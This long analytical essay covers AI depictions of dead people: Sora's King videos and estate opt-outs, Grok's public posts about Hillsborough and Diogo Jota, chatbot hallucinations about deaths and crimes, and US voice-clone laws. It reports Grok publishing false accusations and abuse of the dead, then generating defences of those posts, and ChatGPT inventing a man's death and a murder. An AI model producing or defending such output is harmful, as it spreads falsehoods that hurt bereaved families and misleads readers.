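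The statement did not specify how long the pause would last. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* took the wording to mean that OpenAI intended to allow videos of King again eventually. BBC's *OpenAI stops 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* noted that users could still make videos of John F. Kennedy, Elizabeth II and Stephen Hawking. If families should have control, it is odd to let strangers use a likeness until the family finds out and objects.

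### Who was "recently deceased"?

OpenAI had already announced a narrower opt-out on 8 October, for public figures who were "recently deceased". Axios reported that the company did not clarify the term. On any ordinary reading, it excluded both fathers whose daughters had complained, since Williams had been dead for 11 years and King for 57. Yet according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*, Sora was already blocking videos of Michael Jackson, who died in 2009.

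The joint statement left out the word "recently", which seemed to open the opt-out to every estate, but the word was back two months later. The Star's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (2025), an AFP report from December, describes an OpenAI spokesman offering the opt-out to representatives of "recently deceased" figures, again without specifying how many years counted as recent.

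The Guardian found that Ozzy Osbourne, Liam Payne and Matthew Perry, who had all died within the previous two years, did not appear in the app. OpenAI may have decided to block people who had recently died without waiting for a request, which would have been a sensible rule and worth announcing. Their absence may also have been accidental, because if the app recognised public figures from a list or model that was two years out of date, it would have treated all three men as living.

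Even a deliberate two-year block would have had limited effect, because it would have applied to only one app. After the film director Rob Reiner was killed in December 2025, AI-generated clips of him were spreading within days.

### The end of Sora

In November 2025 the campaign group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, arguing that the company had rushed out an unsafe product to beat its competitors (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app, and did so on 26 April, but for a different reason. *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up scarce computing power. OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September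 as the closing date for the service that let other companies' software use the model.

OpenAI had still not published a definition of "recently deceased". Its last safety statement for the app, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), came out the day before the announcement and contains no rule for the dead or their estates. It describes a new feature that let users animate photographs of family and friends after declaring that everyone pictured had consented. Dead people cannot consent, so a user could animate a photograph of her late grandmother only by making a false declaration.

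The opt-out policy ended with Sora, but AI videos of dead people continued to circulate. Dolly Parton died on 25 August 2026, and within two weeks her sister Stella was asking people to stop posting AI imitations of her. *Dolly Parton's Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop* (Novak, 2026) quotes Parton as saying in 2023, "I hope nobody can ever replicate me or what I do." That month, Robin Williams's three children revived his official Instagram account to publish authentic photographs, videos and memories, according to Izvestia's *Дети Робина Уильямса решили защитить его образ от ИИ-подделок* (2026). The account doesn't remove any fakes, but it gives people a reliable place to see him.

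### How an opt-out works in practice

An opt-out allows a use until someone with authority objects, so it matters who has that authority. OpenAI accepted requests from "authorized representatives or estate owners", and a dead person's child is not automatically either. In 2014 the King estate's company, which Bernice King's brothers then controlled, sued her for possession of their father's Bible and Nobel medal. In 2025 she approached OpenAI on the company's behalf, so her authority was not in question. If the family had been less united, OpenAI would have had to decide whose claim to authority to believe.

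The representative must also prove their authority. The Guardian reported in October that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle requests. OpenAI could have asked for a will, a trust document or a court's appointment of an executor. A strict check would exclude many ordinary families who never went to court because the person left little property, but without one an impostor could censor videos of a politician he admired.

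Anyone can make the videos until a request to block them arrives. Sora users could use King's likeness for 16 days before the pause, and blocking new videos did not remove copies already on other sites. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a post on the University of Miami Law Review's website, makes a similar point about damage done before the announcement. Relatives also have to find out which videos are circulating, usually by seeing them. Kelly Carlin-McCall, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, was getting daily emails about AI videos of him and called fighting them "overwhelming, and depressing". A family that gets one developer to block videos has to start again with the next. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP that OpenAI had "mostly" stopped the King videos but that some other model would lack the same safeguards.

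Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI, told the BBC that the approach "raises questions about who gets protection from synthetic resurrection and who doesn't". Many dead people have no well-known or well-funded estate to speak for them, but King had a company to manage his legacy and a daughter who is a lawyer. Valinsky reports in *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* that the joint statement also thanked John Hope Bryant and the AI Ethics Council. Bryant had founded that council with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a connection to the company that few bereaved families have.

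Fame alone was not enough to get a public response from OpenAI. Ilyasah Shabazz, a daughter of Malcolm X, had called the videos of her father "deeply disrespectful and hurtful", but the Guardian found no public statement from OpenAI about him like the one about King. Less famous people have even less chance of a response. A marcher who stood behind King in 1963 may appear in hundreds of archive photographs and have no estate. Private people who left few pictures online were safer at first because the model had no information about their faces, but the photograph feature removed that protection.

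### Satire, teaching and the power of estates

There are good reasons to depict the dead without asking their heirs. One Sora video showed Karl Marx queuing for the Black Friday sales, a joke that works only if viewers recognise him. A history teacher might want to show her class King writing his letter from Birmingham jail, which nobody filmed. A documentary maker might reconstruct how the FBI secretly recorded King in hotel rooms, or how it sent him an anonymous letter in 1964 that he took as an invitation to kill himself. If the estate's permission were required, it could reasonably refuse because it found such scenes painful, and the public would lose an account of what its government did.

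King's estate already has considerable power over how others present him. When Ava DuVernay directed *Selma* (2014), another studio held the film rights to his speeches, so she wrote imitations of them. That restriction came from copyright, but control over his likeness could have similar effects. An estate's approval also doesn't guarantee respect. In 2018 King's estate licensed one of his sermons for a Super Bowl truck advertisement, although he had warned in the same sermon against being talked into buying cars.

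The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, as *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* points out, so OpenAI was free to refuse these videos. Its choices still matter to free expression if only a few companies offer good video models. Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* expresses sympathy for the King family but warns that powerful living people could demand the same treatment, until some generators allow mockery of only one political party and others allow no videos of real people.

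FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, opposes the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would require permission for realistic digital copies of people. It argues that the law can already punish AI-generated expression that amounts to fraud or defamation. This argument is strong for living people, but existing law offers King very little protection, because nobody can defame the dead under American law and a video of him shoplifting is not usually a fraud.

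Limits on realistic video are also easier to justify than limits on speech in general. DuVernay could tell King's story with an actor whom nobody mistook for King, and a critic can attack King in an essay or a cartoon. Unlike these forms, synthetic footage that looks genuine can make people doubt real recordings. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University, told AFP that the main problem with misinformation is less that people believe it than that they stop trusting real news. It would be a serious loss if people stopped trusting the films of King's speeches, because they are important historical evidence.

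OpenAI could have protected King with a narrower rule against racist degradation of any real person, living or dead. The rule would have applied from the first day, would not have depended on an estate, and would have left the history teacher free to make her video. It was also technically feasible. In the system card, OpenAI reported that Sora's filters caught 96.8 percent of the extremist and hateful videos in its tests and wrongly blocked under one percent of harmless ones. It reported no separate results for videos of dead people, and the King clips show that the filters or the policy behind them had a large gap.

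### One request under four rules

Suppose a user asks for a realistic video of a named person shoplifting, as some did with King. The person could also be the retired chemistry teacher, if she died in 2025, or Thomas Jefferson, who died in 1826. Under the opt-in rule, the heirs must agree first, however long ago the person died. Under the fixed-period rule, they must agree only if the person died within the last 70 years. Otherwise, anyone may make the video. The NO FAKES Act would let heirs keep control for up to 70 years, and OpenAI has supported it, according to Hoodline.

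| Rule | King | The chemistry teacher | Jefferson |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Allowed | Allowed, if the user has a photograph | Allowed |
| Opt-out | Allowed until the estate objects | Allowed until her children discover it and prove their authority | Allowed, since he has no estate to object |
| Opt-in | Blocked unless the estate agrees | Blocked unless her children agree | Blocked, since nobody has authority to agree |
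| Fixed period of 70 years | Blocked until 2038 unless the estate agrees | Blocked until 2095 unless her children agree | Allowed |

An opt-out would barely protect the teacher, because a former pupil with a grudge could post the video to a local group that her children never see. Her neighbours might also believe it, whereas few people would believe that King had robbed a modern shop. The opt-out therefore protects her less than it protects King, even though a false video could more easily discredit her.

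An opt-in rule protects her without any effort from her family, but it makes Jefferson's likeness permanently unavailable. Giving his descendants authority over it would not help much. In 2002 the association of his recognised descendants voted against admitting the descendants of Sally Hemings, an enslaved woman whose children most historians now think he fathered. If a documentary maker had needed the association's permission to show the two together, it might well have refused.

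A fixed period solves Jefferson's case and protects the teacher for as long as anyone is likely to remember her. It does not work well for King, because it applies the same limit to every video of him. Until 2038 his estate could refuse the reconstruction of the FBI's surveillance as easily as the shoplifting video. A period of 25 years, the length of Robin Williams's restriction, would have allowed both from 1993.

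A better policy would treat private and historical people differently. Videos of a private person who died within the last few decades should require the family's consent first, as suggested earlier for chatbots. For historical figures such as King or Jefferson, the developer should allow clearly labelled depictions without permission and refuse degrading ones without waiting for a complaint. King's estate could report videos that the filters missed, but could not veto a documentary. The developer would sometimes misjudge whether a video mocks King for his race or mocks a politician who misquotes him.

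## Grok's posts about Hillsborough and Diogo Jota

A chatbot can misrepresent dead people without imitating them. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly from its own account when users address it in posts on Musk's social network X. On 7 March 2026 someone asked it for a "vulgar post" about Liverpool football club and its fans. JOE (2026) quotes the request, which mentioned the stadium disasters at Hillsborough and Heysel and told Grok not to hold back. Grok blamed Liverpool supporters for Hillsborough, a crush at a match in Sheffield in 1989 that killed 97 of them.

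Another user told Grok to "vulgarly roast the brother killer Diogo Jota". Jota, a Liverpool forward, had died in a car crash with his brother, André Silva, in July 2025. Grok accused him of murdering his brother, according to Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes*. Other posts mocked the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players. Sky News' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* also found racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism among the replies to "vulgar" requests.

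### Complaints, removals and the regulator

Sky Sports reported that both clubs complained to X. The British government's technology department called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". Ian Byrne, a Liverpool MP who was at Hillsborough in 1989, accused the platform of perpetuating "lies and smears".

Sports Illustrated's *‘Sickening, Irresponsible’—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* reported that X removed the posts on the Sunday, but Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported on the Monday that some were still visible. Perhaps X removed the posts users had flagged and missed others.

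An X executive, Wifredo Fernández, happened to be giving evidence to MPs that Monday and called the responses "unacceptable" (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said that X had acted on the posts under its policies and that engineers were investigating to prevent a repeat. Meanwhile, Grok was generating replies that defended the posts. One included the claim that Grok had followed users' prompts "without added censorship". These replies are weak evidence of xAI's own position, since a language model will generate a defence of its output as readily as an apology.

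Sky News noticed that Grok was not answering some "vulgar" requests, possibly because engineers had blocked certain words. X announced no change at the time. Blocking the word "vulgar" would be a poor remedy because a user could ask politely who caused Hillsborough and still get the wrong answer.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was already investigating X over Grok's sexualised images of real people. Ofcom (2026) had explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot's output when users share it with each other or find it through a search, but generally not when it stays in a private conversation. The football posts were public, so the Act could apply to them, but only if they were illegal as well as offensive. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

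By mid-October Ofcom had announced no action over the football posts. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists Ofcom's steps against X that year, including an audit of Grok's behaviour in February and March and commitments in May on illegal hate and terrorist content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. It does not mention the dead, and the only changes it credits to X concern access to pornography. Fernández's assurance about the football posts deserves some caution, because he gave MPs a similar one about the sexualised images, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes findings that Grok was still making them, even for users who said the subject had not consented.

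### Falsehood, insult and publication

The posts made false accusations, insulted people for having died, and appeared where bereaved relatives could easily see them. A developer needs a separate rule for each fault because each can occur without the others.

Police officers blamed the fans for the Hillsborough disaster from the first day, and *The Sun* printed their story under the headline "The Truth". In 2016 the jury at new inquests found that the victims had been unlawfully killed and that supporters' behaviour had played no part in causing the disaster. But decades of articles and posts repeat the lie, and a model that learns from such text can easily reproduce it. Social Media Today reports that Grok also draws on X posts almost in real time. The same article calls the remarks "not actually misinformation" because they referred to actual events, but this is a mistake, because the remarks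 blamed the fans for a disaster they did not cause.

The claim about Jota also distorts a real event. Spanish police said soon after the crash that he had probably been driving, probably too fast, and that a tyre appeared to have burst as the car overtook another. Nothing in their account suggests murder. A rule against falsehood would have required Grok to first reject the words "brother killer" in the request. The rule should apply equally to polite answers in private chats, which readers are more likely to believe.

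To be accurate, Grok would also have had to treat the two disasters in the Liverpool request differently. At Heysel, in Brussels in 1985, Liverpool supporters charged at Juventus fans, a wall collapsed in the panic, and 39 people died. A Belgian court convicted 14 Liverpool supporters of manslaughter. A model that refused to state these facts to avoid upsetting Liverpool fans would fail the families of the Heysel dead.

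An accurate model could still produce cruel output, such as a joke about the Munich crash that contains no false claims. In English football this kind of abuse is called tragedy chanting, and Sports Illustrated recalls that the managers of Liverpool and Manchester United jointly asked fans to stop it in 2023. Grok also blamed Rangers, the Glasgow club, for the Ibrox disaster of 1971, in which 66 people died on a stadium staircase. That claim had some legal support, because a Scottish court held in 1974 that the club's negligence had caused the accident. The fault was in the abuse, which a supporter of a rival club had asked for. A suitable rule would have the model decline to write abuse whose whole point is that real people died, and offer another target, such as the rival club's results.

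Whether a chatbot's reply is published depends on the product as much as on the model. A crude joke in a private chat reaches only the person who asked for it, but on X it can reach a victim's sister who has searched for her brother's name. Even accurate, sober text can hurt, such as when a stranger asks a chatbot to describe a victim's injuries underneath a family's anniversary message. Developers can therefore set a stricter standard for public replies than for private ones, and give relatives a quick way to report a post. Users can still publish a joke from a private chat, but they do so under their own names or accounts.

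| Output | False? | Gratuitous insult? | Placed before the bereaved? | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A polite private answer blaming fans for Hillsborough | Yes | No | No | Give the inquest's findings |
| A crude private joke about the Munich crash | No | Yes | No | Decline, and offer a joke about something else |
| An accurate account of a victim's injuries under a family's memorial post | No | No | Yes | Leave it out of the public thread |
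| Grok's post about Jota | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reject the accusation and decline the abuse |

### Why the dead have no claim for defamation

In English law, a defamation claim belongs to the person defamed and ends when that person dies. In 1934, Parliament allowed most civil claims to pass to a dead person's estate, but it excluded defamation. American law is much the same. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, someone who publishes defamatory matter about a dead person is not liable to the estate or the relatives. There are small exceptions, such as in Rhode Island, where an estate can sue over a false obituary published within three months of the death.

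Relatives can sue if a statement damages their own reputations, but calling Jota a murderer does not accuse his widow or parents of anything. English courts also rarely let one member of a large group, such as the Hillsborough survivors, sue over a statement about the whole group. So the two worst accusations probably gave nobody a libel claim.

There are good reasons for this rule. In England the defendant in a libel case has to prove that a damaging statement is true, which becomes harder as witnesses die, and nobody can cross-examine the dead. If heirs could sue, a biographer could face lawsuits from her subject's great-grandchildren. Such lawsuits could also keep serious allegations from the public. Fear of a libel action helped to keep allegations of sexual abuse against the broadcaster Jimmy Savile out of the press during his lifetime. He died in October 2011, ITV broadcast the allegations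 a year later, and hundreds of people then came forward. If his estate had been able to sue, those people might have waited longer.

The rule can also be very hard on families. A girl murdered Diane Watson in Glasgow in 1991, and Diane's parents, Margaret and James, thought that press accounts of the killing falsely attacked her character. Their son took his own life the following year and was holding copies of the articles when he died. The Watsons campaigned for decades to let relatives sue, but in 2017 the Scottish Law Commission recommended no change.

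This leaves much of the matter to developers. A false accusation against a living person may lead to a lawsuit, so a developer has a financial reason to prevent it, but there is almost no such risk if the person died last year. OpenAI's exemption for "historical figures" in Sora made a similar distinction. Yet the arguments against letting heirs sue hardly apply to a developer's own rule on accuracy. Correcting a model's answer about Hillsborough doesn't make anyone pay damages or deter historians from writing, and the developer can revise a correction that turns out to be wrong.

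It is also uncertain whether a developer is liable for what users ask its model to produce, even when the victim is alive. *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Labour MP Jess Asato's High Court claim against xAI, which tests this question for sexualised images.

### Invented deaths and crimes

Grok's users wanted something offensive, but models also make serious errors about death in reply to innocent questions. In 2023 the privacy specialist Alexander Hanff asked ChatGPT who he was. He reported in *The Register* that it gave a partly accurate biography but wrongly gave 2019 as the year of his death. When he asked for evidence, it supplied a link to a nonexistent obituary in *The Guardian*.

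In 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. No such crime had taken place, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. A neighbour who recognised those details would have had some reason to believe the rest. In 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority, relying on a European rule that companies must keep personal data accurate. That rule protects only living people, so Holmen's family could not have used it if he had been dead.

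A filter for hostile language would have caught neither error, because both men asked a neutral question and got a neutral-sounding reply. The former pupil who asks why the school dismissed the chemistry teacher could get the same kind of reply. A model with no reliable source on the dismissal may supply a plausible reason, such as an affair or missing money, and nobody alive may know enough to correct it. The model should say that it has no reliable information. It should also be more cautious about making an accusation than about giving a date of birth, because a false accusation would do more damage.

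### The free-speech reply

Reason, an American libertarian magazine, defended both X and its users. It argued that Grok is "merely a tool" that produces nothing until somebody prompts it, so holding X responsible for the result is "nonsensical". It also argued that users should be free to make tasteless posts without a visit from the police. It cited a figure from *The Times* of 33 arrests a day in Britain over offensive online messages.

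Calling Grok a tool fits the Jota post better than the Hillsborough one. The user who called Jota a "brother killer" supplied the lie and deserves much of the blame. But the Liverpool request, as JOE quotes it, only named Hillsborough, without any claim about who was at fault. Unlike a word processor, Grok added the false accusation itself and published it under its own name. X also chose to connect the model to a public feed, and could have required users to review a reply and post it themselves.

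Whether such jokes are lawful depends on the country. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the US Supreme Court protected a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral with signs thanking God for dead soldiers, partly because the picketers stood on public land well away from the service. English law is stricter. In 2023 a court fined a man £1,000 for wearing a football shirt that mocked the 97 Hillsborough dead, and banned him from matches for four years. Grok's public defence of its posts included the claim that they were not hate speech under British law because football fans are not a protected group. That claim is correct but incomplete, because prosecutors in tragedy-chanting cases rely on public order offences, which do not require the victims to belong to such a group. Applying those offences to Grok is harder, since they depend partly on someone's intention or awareness, and both a user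 and a company contributed to the post.

Reason has better grounds for distrusting the government's language. "British values and decency" is no standard for deciding what people may publish. A company facing a fine of a tenth of its revenue might well stop its model from discussing Hillsborough at all, which would harm the bereaved families, among others. They spent decades disputing official accounts, including inquest verdicts of accidental death that stood from 1991 until a court quashed them in 2012. If the government had had the power in the 1990s to suppress false claims about the disaster, it might have used that power against them.

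This is a strong argument against punishing people for tasteless jokes, but it gives little reason to oblige a company to write them, since a fan whom Grok refuses can still type the insult himself. The magazine's example of a user wronged by the law is also weak. It says Lucy Connolly, who received a 31-month sentence, had criticised mass immigration, but she had pleaded guilty to inciting racial hatred with a post about setting fire to hotels housing asylum seekers. Even if her sentence was too long, her case has little in common with a chatbot declining to mock a car crash.

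### What a model should still write about the dead

A rule against false and gratuitous abuse could easily lead a model to flatter everyone who has died and refuse to discuss their wrongdoing, which would also distort the record. Savile died before any court could try him, so a model that required a conviction before describing someone's crimes could never describe his. A model should instead report what the police and official inquiries found, say who made each allegation, and mention that he never stood trial.

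The same goes for opinion. When Henry Kissinger died in 2023, *Rolling Stone* called him a war criminal in the headline of its obituary, while other publications praised his diplomacy. A student who asks for the harshest assessments of his career should get them, with the critics' names and evidence, without having to read a tribute first. A satirist should be able to get help with a sketch in which Kissinger negotiates his way out of hell, since the joke concerns what he did in office and nobody will mistake it for a report.

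Some insults are affectionate. At Graham Chapman's memorial service in 1989, his fellow Monty Python member John Cleese called him a "freeloading bastard" and explained that Chapman would never have forgiven him for missing the chance to shock everyone. A model should help with a eulogy like that, because the insult comes from a friend who believes the dead man would have wanted it. The request for a roast of Jota contained only an accusation and an instruction to be vulgar, with no sign of affection.

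Questions about how someone died are usually legitimate. If someone asks about Jota's crash, a good answer would give the police findings, including the uncomfortable one that he was probably driving, and make clear which were provisional. A model should be more restrained about private people. If a neighbour asks how the chemistry teacher died, it can repeat what a published inquest report concluded. It should not infer suicide from a death notice that said "suddenly, at home" and asked for donations to a mental health charity. If her daughter uploads the coroner's report and asks what a paragraph means, the model should explain it fully.

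## Cloned voices of dead performers, and the laws that cover them

Diogo Jota's family had no libel claim over Grok's accusation because he was dead. A famous singer's estate is in a stronger position if someone clones her voice, since several American states treat a voice as property that heirs can own. Legislators wrote most of these laws with performers in mind, and the laws help everyone else much less.

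### How a voice clone works

Many voice-cloning systems have two parts. The first, a speaker encoder, turns a recording into a list of a few hundred numbers describing how the speaker sounds. Engineers train it on short clips of thousands of people until clips of the same person get similar lists and clips of different people get dissimilar ones. Because each person says different things in different clips, the lists have to reflect features such as pitch and timbre rather than the words.

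The second part is a speech model, which generates audio from a text and one of these summaries. If *x* is the text, *s* the summary and *a*₁, *a*₂, … the successive pieces of sound, the model chooses each piece according to

*p*(*aₜ* | *a*₁, …, *aₜ*₋₁, *x*, *s*).

The model takes the voice, *s*, from the chemistry teacher's voicemails and the text, *x*, from what her son types. Nothing in the formula compares the two, so the model will read out a poem, a confession or an advertisement in her voice whether or not she would have said those words.

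Cloning a voice takes very little audio. In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a model that could imitate a voice it hadn't been trained on when prompted with a three-second recording. OpenAI's Voice Engine, announced in 2024, needed 15 seconds. A voicemail greeting is therefore long enough. Longer recordings still make a better clone, because a cheerful greeting contains no evidence of how the speaker sounded when angry or moved. The model fills in those missing tones with patterns from other people's voices in its training data.

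For songs, producers often use voice conversion instead. A living singer performs the song, and software gives the recording a dead singer's timbre while keeping the melody and the living singer's timing and phrasing.

### Bourdain's email and Carlin's jokes

The chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain took his own life in June 2018. In Morgan Neville's documentary *Roadrunner* (2021), a clone of Bourdain's voice reads a bleak email that he had sent to a friend, the artist David Choe. Neville had given a software company more than ten hours of Bourdain's speech to make the clone, and he used it for three passages in the film. Helen Rosner of *The New Yorker* asked him how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading the email. Neville told her that viewers wouldn't be able to identify the other two passages, and added, "We can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later."

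Neville pointed out in his defense that Bourdain had written all the words. He also told *GQ* that he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor, and that they thought Bourdain would have been fine with it. His widow, Ottavia Busia-Bourdain, from whom he had separated, publicly denied saying so.

Documentary makers often have actors read letters by dead people, which is generally accepted because viewers know that the actor is interpreting the letter. A question such as "Are you happy?" can sound concerned, envious or sarcastic, and Bourdain never recorded his own reading. The film presented a software-made reading as his, in a story that leads up to his suicide. A caption saying that the reading was synthetic would have removed most of the problem and barely changed the film.

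In January 2024 the comedy podcast *Dudesy*, hosted by Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen, released an hour-long special called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. It used a clone of Carlin's voice to deliver new jokes about mass shootings, social media and AI, nearly 16 years after his death. Unlike Neville, the makers were open about the imitation and began the special with the statement "What you're about to hear is not George Carlin."

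The hosts presented the special as the work of an AI system that had studied Carlin's routines. His estate sued them later that month for infringing his copyrights and his right of publicity. A spokeswoman for Sasso then said that Kultgen had written the whole special. The two sides settled in April, so no court decided whether the special was lawful. The hosts agreed to remove it permanently and never again to use Carlin's voice, image or likeness without the estate's approval. Neither side disclosed whether the settlement included a payment.

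If Kultgen did write the jokes, he was doing roughly what impressionists have always done, and copyright does not protect a comedian's style. The estate had a stronger complaint about the voice. Carlin was admired for writing his own material and meaning it, and people could come to associate him with an hour of someone else's opinions delivered in his voice, especially once clips circulated without the opening statement. A labelling rule would have fixed most of what was wrong in *Roadrunner* but done little for Carlin's estate.

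### Voices that estates license

In July 2024 the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs announced agreements with the estates of Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier. Users of its reading app could have Garland's voice read them an article or a novel. Under the terms, users could listen privately in the app but could not make recordings for others. ElevenLabs did not publish what it paid. Garland's daughter, Liza Minnelli, supported the project.

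These terms restrict who can hear Garland's voice but let it read almost any text the user supplies, including texts she would have hated. That seems acceptable for private listening, since the user chose the text and will not mistake it for Garland's opinion. It would not be acceptable for a podcast or an advertisement.

James Earl Jones, who voiced Darth Vader in *Star Wars*, agreed before his death in September 2024 that the film company could recreate his Vader voice. In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Vader to its game *Fortnite*, with the family's approval. A Google language model generated the character's replies, and an ElevenLabs model produced the voice. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic issued a fix within the hour. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, filed a complaint arguing that the company had replaced work by living actors without bargaining with the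 union.

Unlike Bourdain and Carlin, Jones had given his own permission, and it was for a fictional character whose remarks nobody would attribute to him. The swearing still shows why a licence needs to cover the words as well as the sound. An estate could require approval of each script. For a system that answers freely, it could list the subjects the system must refuse and keep the right to switch it off.

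### Three state laws

Tennessee adopted its right of publicity in 1984 specifically to protect Elvis Presley's estate, according to *Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (2025), a law journal article. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, extended the right to voices from 1 July 2024. The amended law, reproduced in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), defines an "individual" as a "human being, living or dead", and a "voice" as any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated.

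Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*, a law firm's summary, lists three grounds for a lawsuit. The first is knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness to advertise or raise funds. The second is making a voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that this was not authorised. The third is distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, the second and third grounds need no commercial context, which makes the new act much broader than the old one.

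California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, requires the heirs' consent to use a digital replica of a dead celebrity in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording. State law already gave heirs control over the use of the celebrity's voice in advertising and merchandise, but it largely exempted films, recordings and other expressive works, a gap that mattered in Carlin's case. AB 1836 defines a replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation of an identifiable person in a performance that the person did not give or that was fundamentally altered.

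New York's law on deceased performers, section 50-f of its Civil Rights Law, took effect in May 2021. It originally covered replicas in scripted works and live musical performances only if they were likely to deceive the public about whether the heirs had agreed. A conspicuous disclaimer was enough to avoid liability. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that widened the definition of a replica and strengthened the requirement to get consent from heirs or executors. The amendment appears to have removed the disclaimer option.

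| | Tennessee | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Everyone | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death, or gained it because of their death | Professional performers, and others with commercial value, who had their permanent home in the state and died on or after 29 May 2021 |
| How long after death | Ten years, then until the estate goes two years without commercial use | 70 years | 40 years |
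| Main exceptions | News, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, portrayals of the person as themselves, and fleeting uses, as far as the First Amendment protects them | News, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, documentary and biographical portrayals, and fleeting uses | News, commentary, criticism, satire, parody, documentary and biographical works, and incidental uses |
| Remedy | Court orders, actual damages and the wrongdoer's profits; also a criminal offence | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | $2,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus profits and possibly punitive damages |

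A court can jail someone convicted of the Tennessee offence for just under a year and fine them up to $2,500 (Bailey and Pinkins, 2024, *First-of-Its-Kind AI Law Addresses Deep Fakes and Voice Clones*). In *The ELVIS Act*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns AI companies that Tennessee's protection may never end for a voice that keeps earning money. In California and New York, heirs must register their claim with the state before they can recover damages, and a family may not learn this until it is too late.

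Even now, these laws might not settle either dispute. Bourdain died too early to be covered by New York's law. Tennessee and California both withdraw the exception for portrayals if the maker intends to create, and does create, the false impression of an authentic recording in which the person took part. Neville's claim that the estate approved would also matter, because a licence from the rightful owner would end the case. Carlin's imitators could argue that their special was satire, but it satirised American society, and AB 1836 does not specify whether satire must target the person whose voice it uses.

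### Lawsuits in Tennessee's name

Dolly Parton died in August 2026 in Tennessee, where she lived. Afterlife AI's *The ELVIS Act, explained* (2026), a page by a company that sells digital personas, reports that an analysis in *Forbes* called her estate the first real test of the act. This is doubtful because Johnny Cash's estate had already used the act against Coca-Cola over an advertisement sung by a tribute performer. According to Complete Music Update's *Johnny Cash estate uses ELVIS Act to sue Coke*, the estate cited fans who thought they were hearing a Cash recording they had missed. The advertisement used no AI, but a human imitation may also count as a "simulation".

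Elvis Presley's estate sued Suno, which uses AI to generate songs from written requests, in a California federal court on 6 November 2026. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the estate submitted nearly 50 recordings that it says infringe Presley's likeness or the estate's copyrights. The estate wants damages, an order to stop, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno replied that it does not allow requests naming particular artists or songs, and that it screens uploaded audio and lyrics.

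The ground for liability that covers tools fits Suno badly, because Suno's main purpose is to make music in general, not to imitate Presley. The estate may do better by arguing that Suno knowingly made his voice available to the public. Suno's ban on artists' names could help either side, because it suggests that the company tried to prevent imitations but also that it knew users wanted them.

Parton's estate could bring a simpler case. Afterlife AI reports that a fake recording of her "final wish" had circulated for months before her death. SmarterArticles' *Dolly Parton and the Tribute Flood* (2026) recounts that after she died, YouTube promoted videos with invented pictures of her in a hospital gown, some labelled as AI-made. Under the act, someone who knowingly posts a fake final wish can be liable without a commercial motive. A label probably wouldn't help, since someone who marks a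 recording as AI-made can hardly claim to have thought it was genuine.

Parton said she hoped nobody could ever replicate her, but her wishes are less clear than that remark suggests. That same year she told reporters, "I'll be around, we'll find ways to keep me here," as Taste of Country reported. Afterlife AI quotes her as saying she would "have to decide how much of that high-tech stuff" she wanted. The act doesn't require her heirs to determine which remark reflected her wishes. It lets them sue over an unauthorised clone or sell an authorised one. Only binding instructions, such as the restrictions Robin Williams arranged before his death, would limit that choice.

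### The NO FAKES bill

Congress is considering a national right to control digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as the Judiciary Committee reported it in June, covers every individual, living or dead. Heirs would hold the right for ten years after a death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in all, by registering and proving authorised public use of the voice or likeness in commerce during the preceding two years. The committee added that a commercially available recording counts as such use, so the heirs of a singer whose albums remain on sale would easily meet that requirement.

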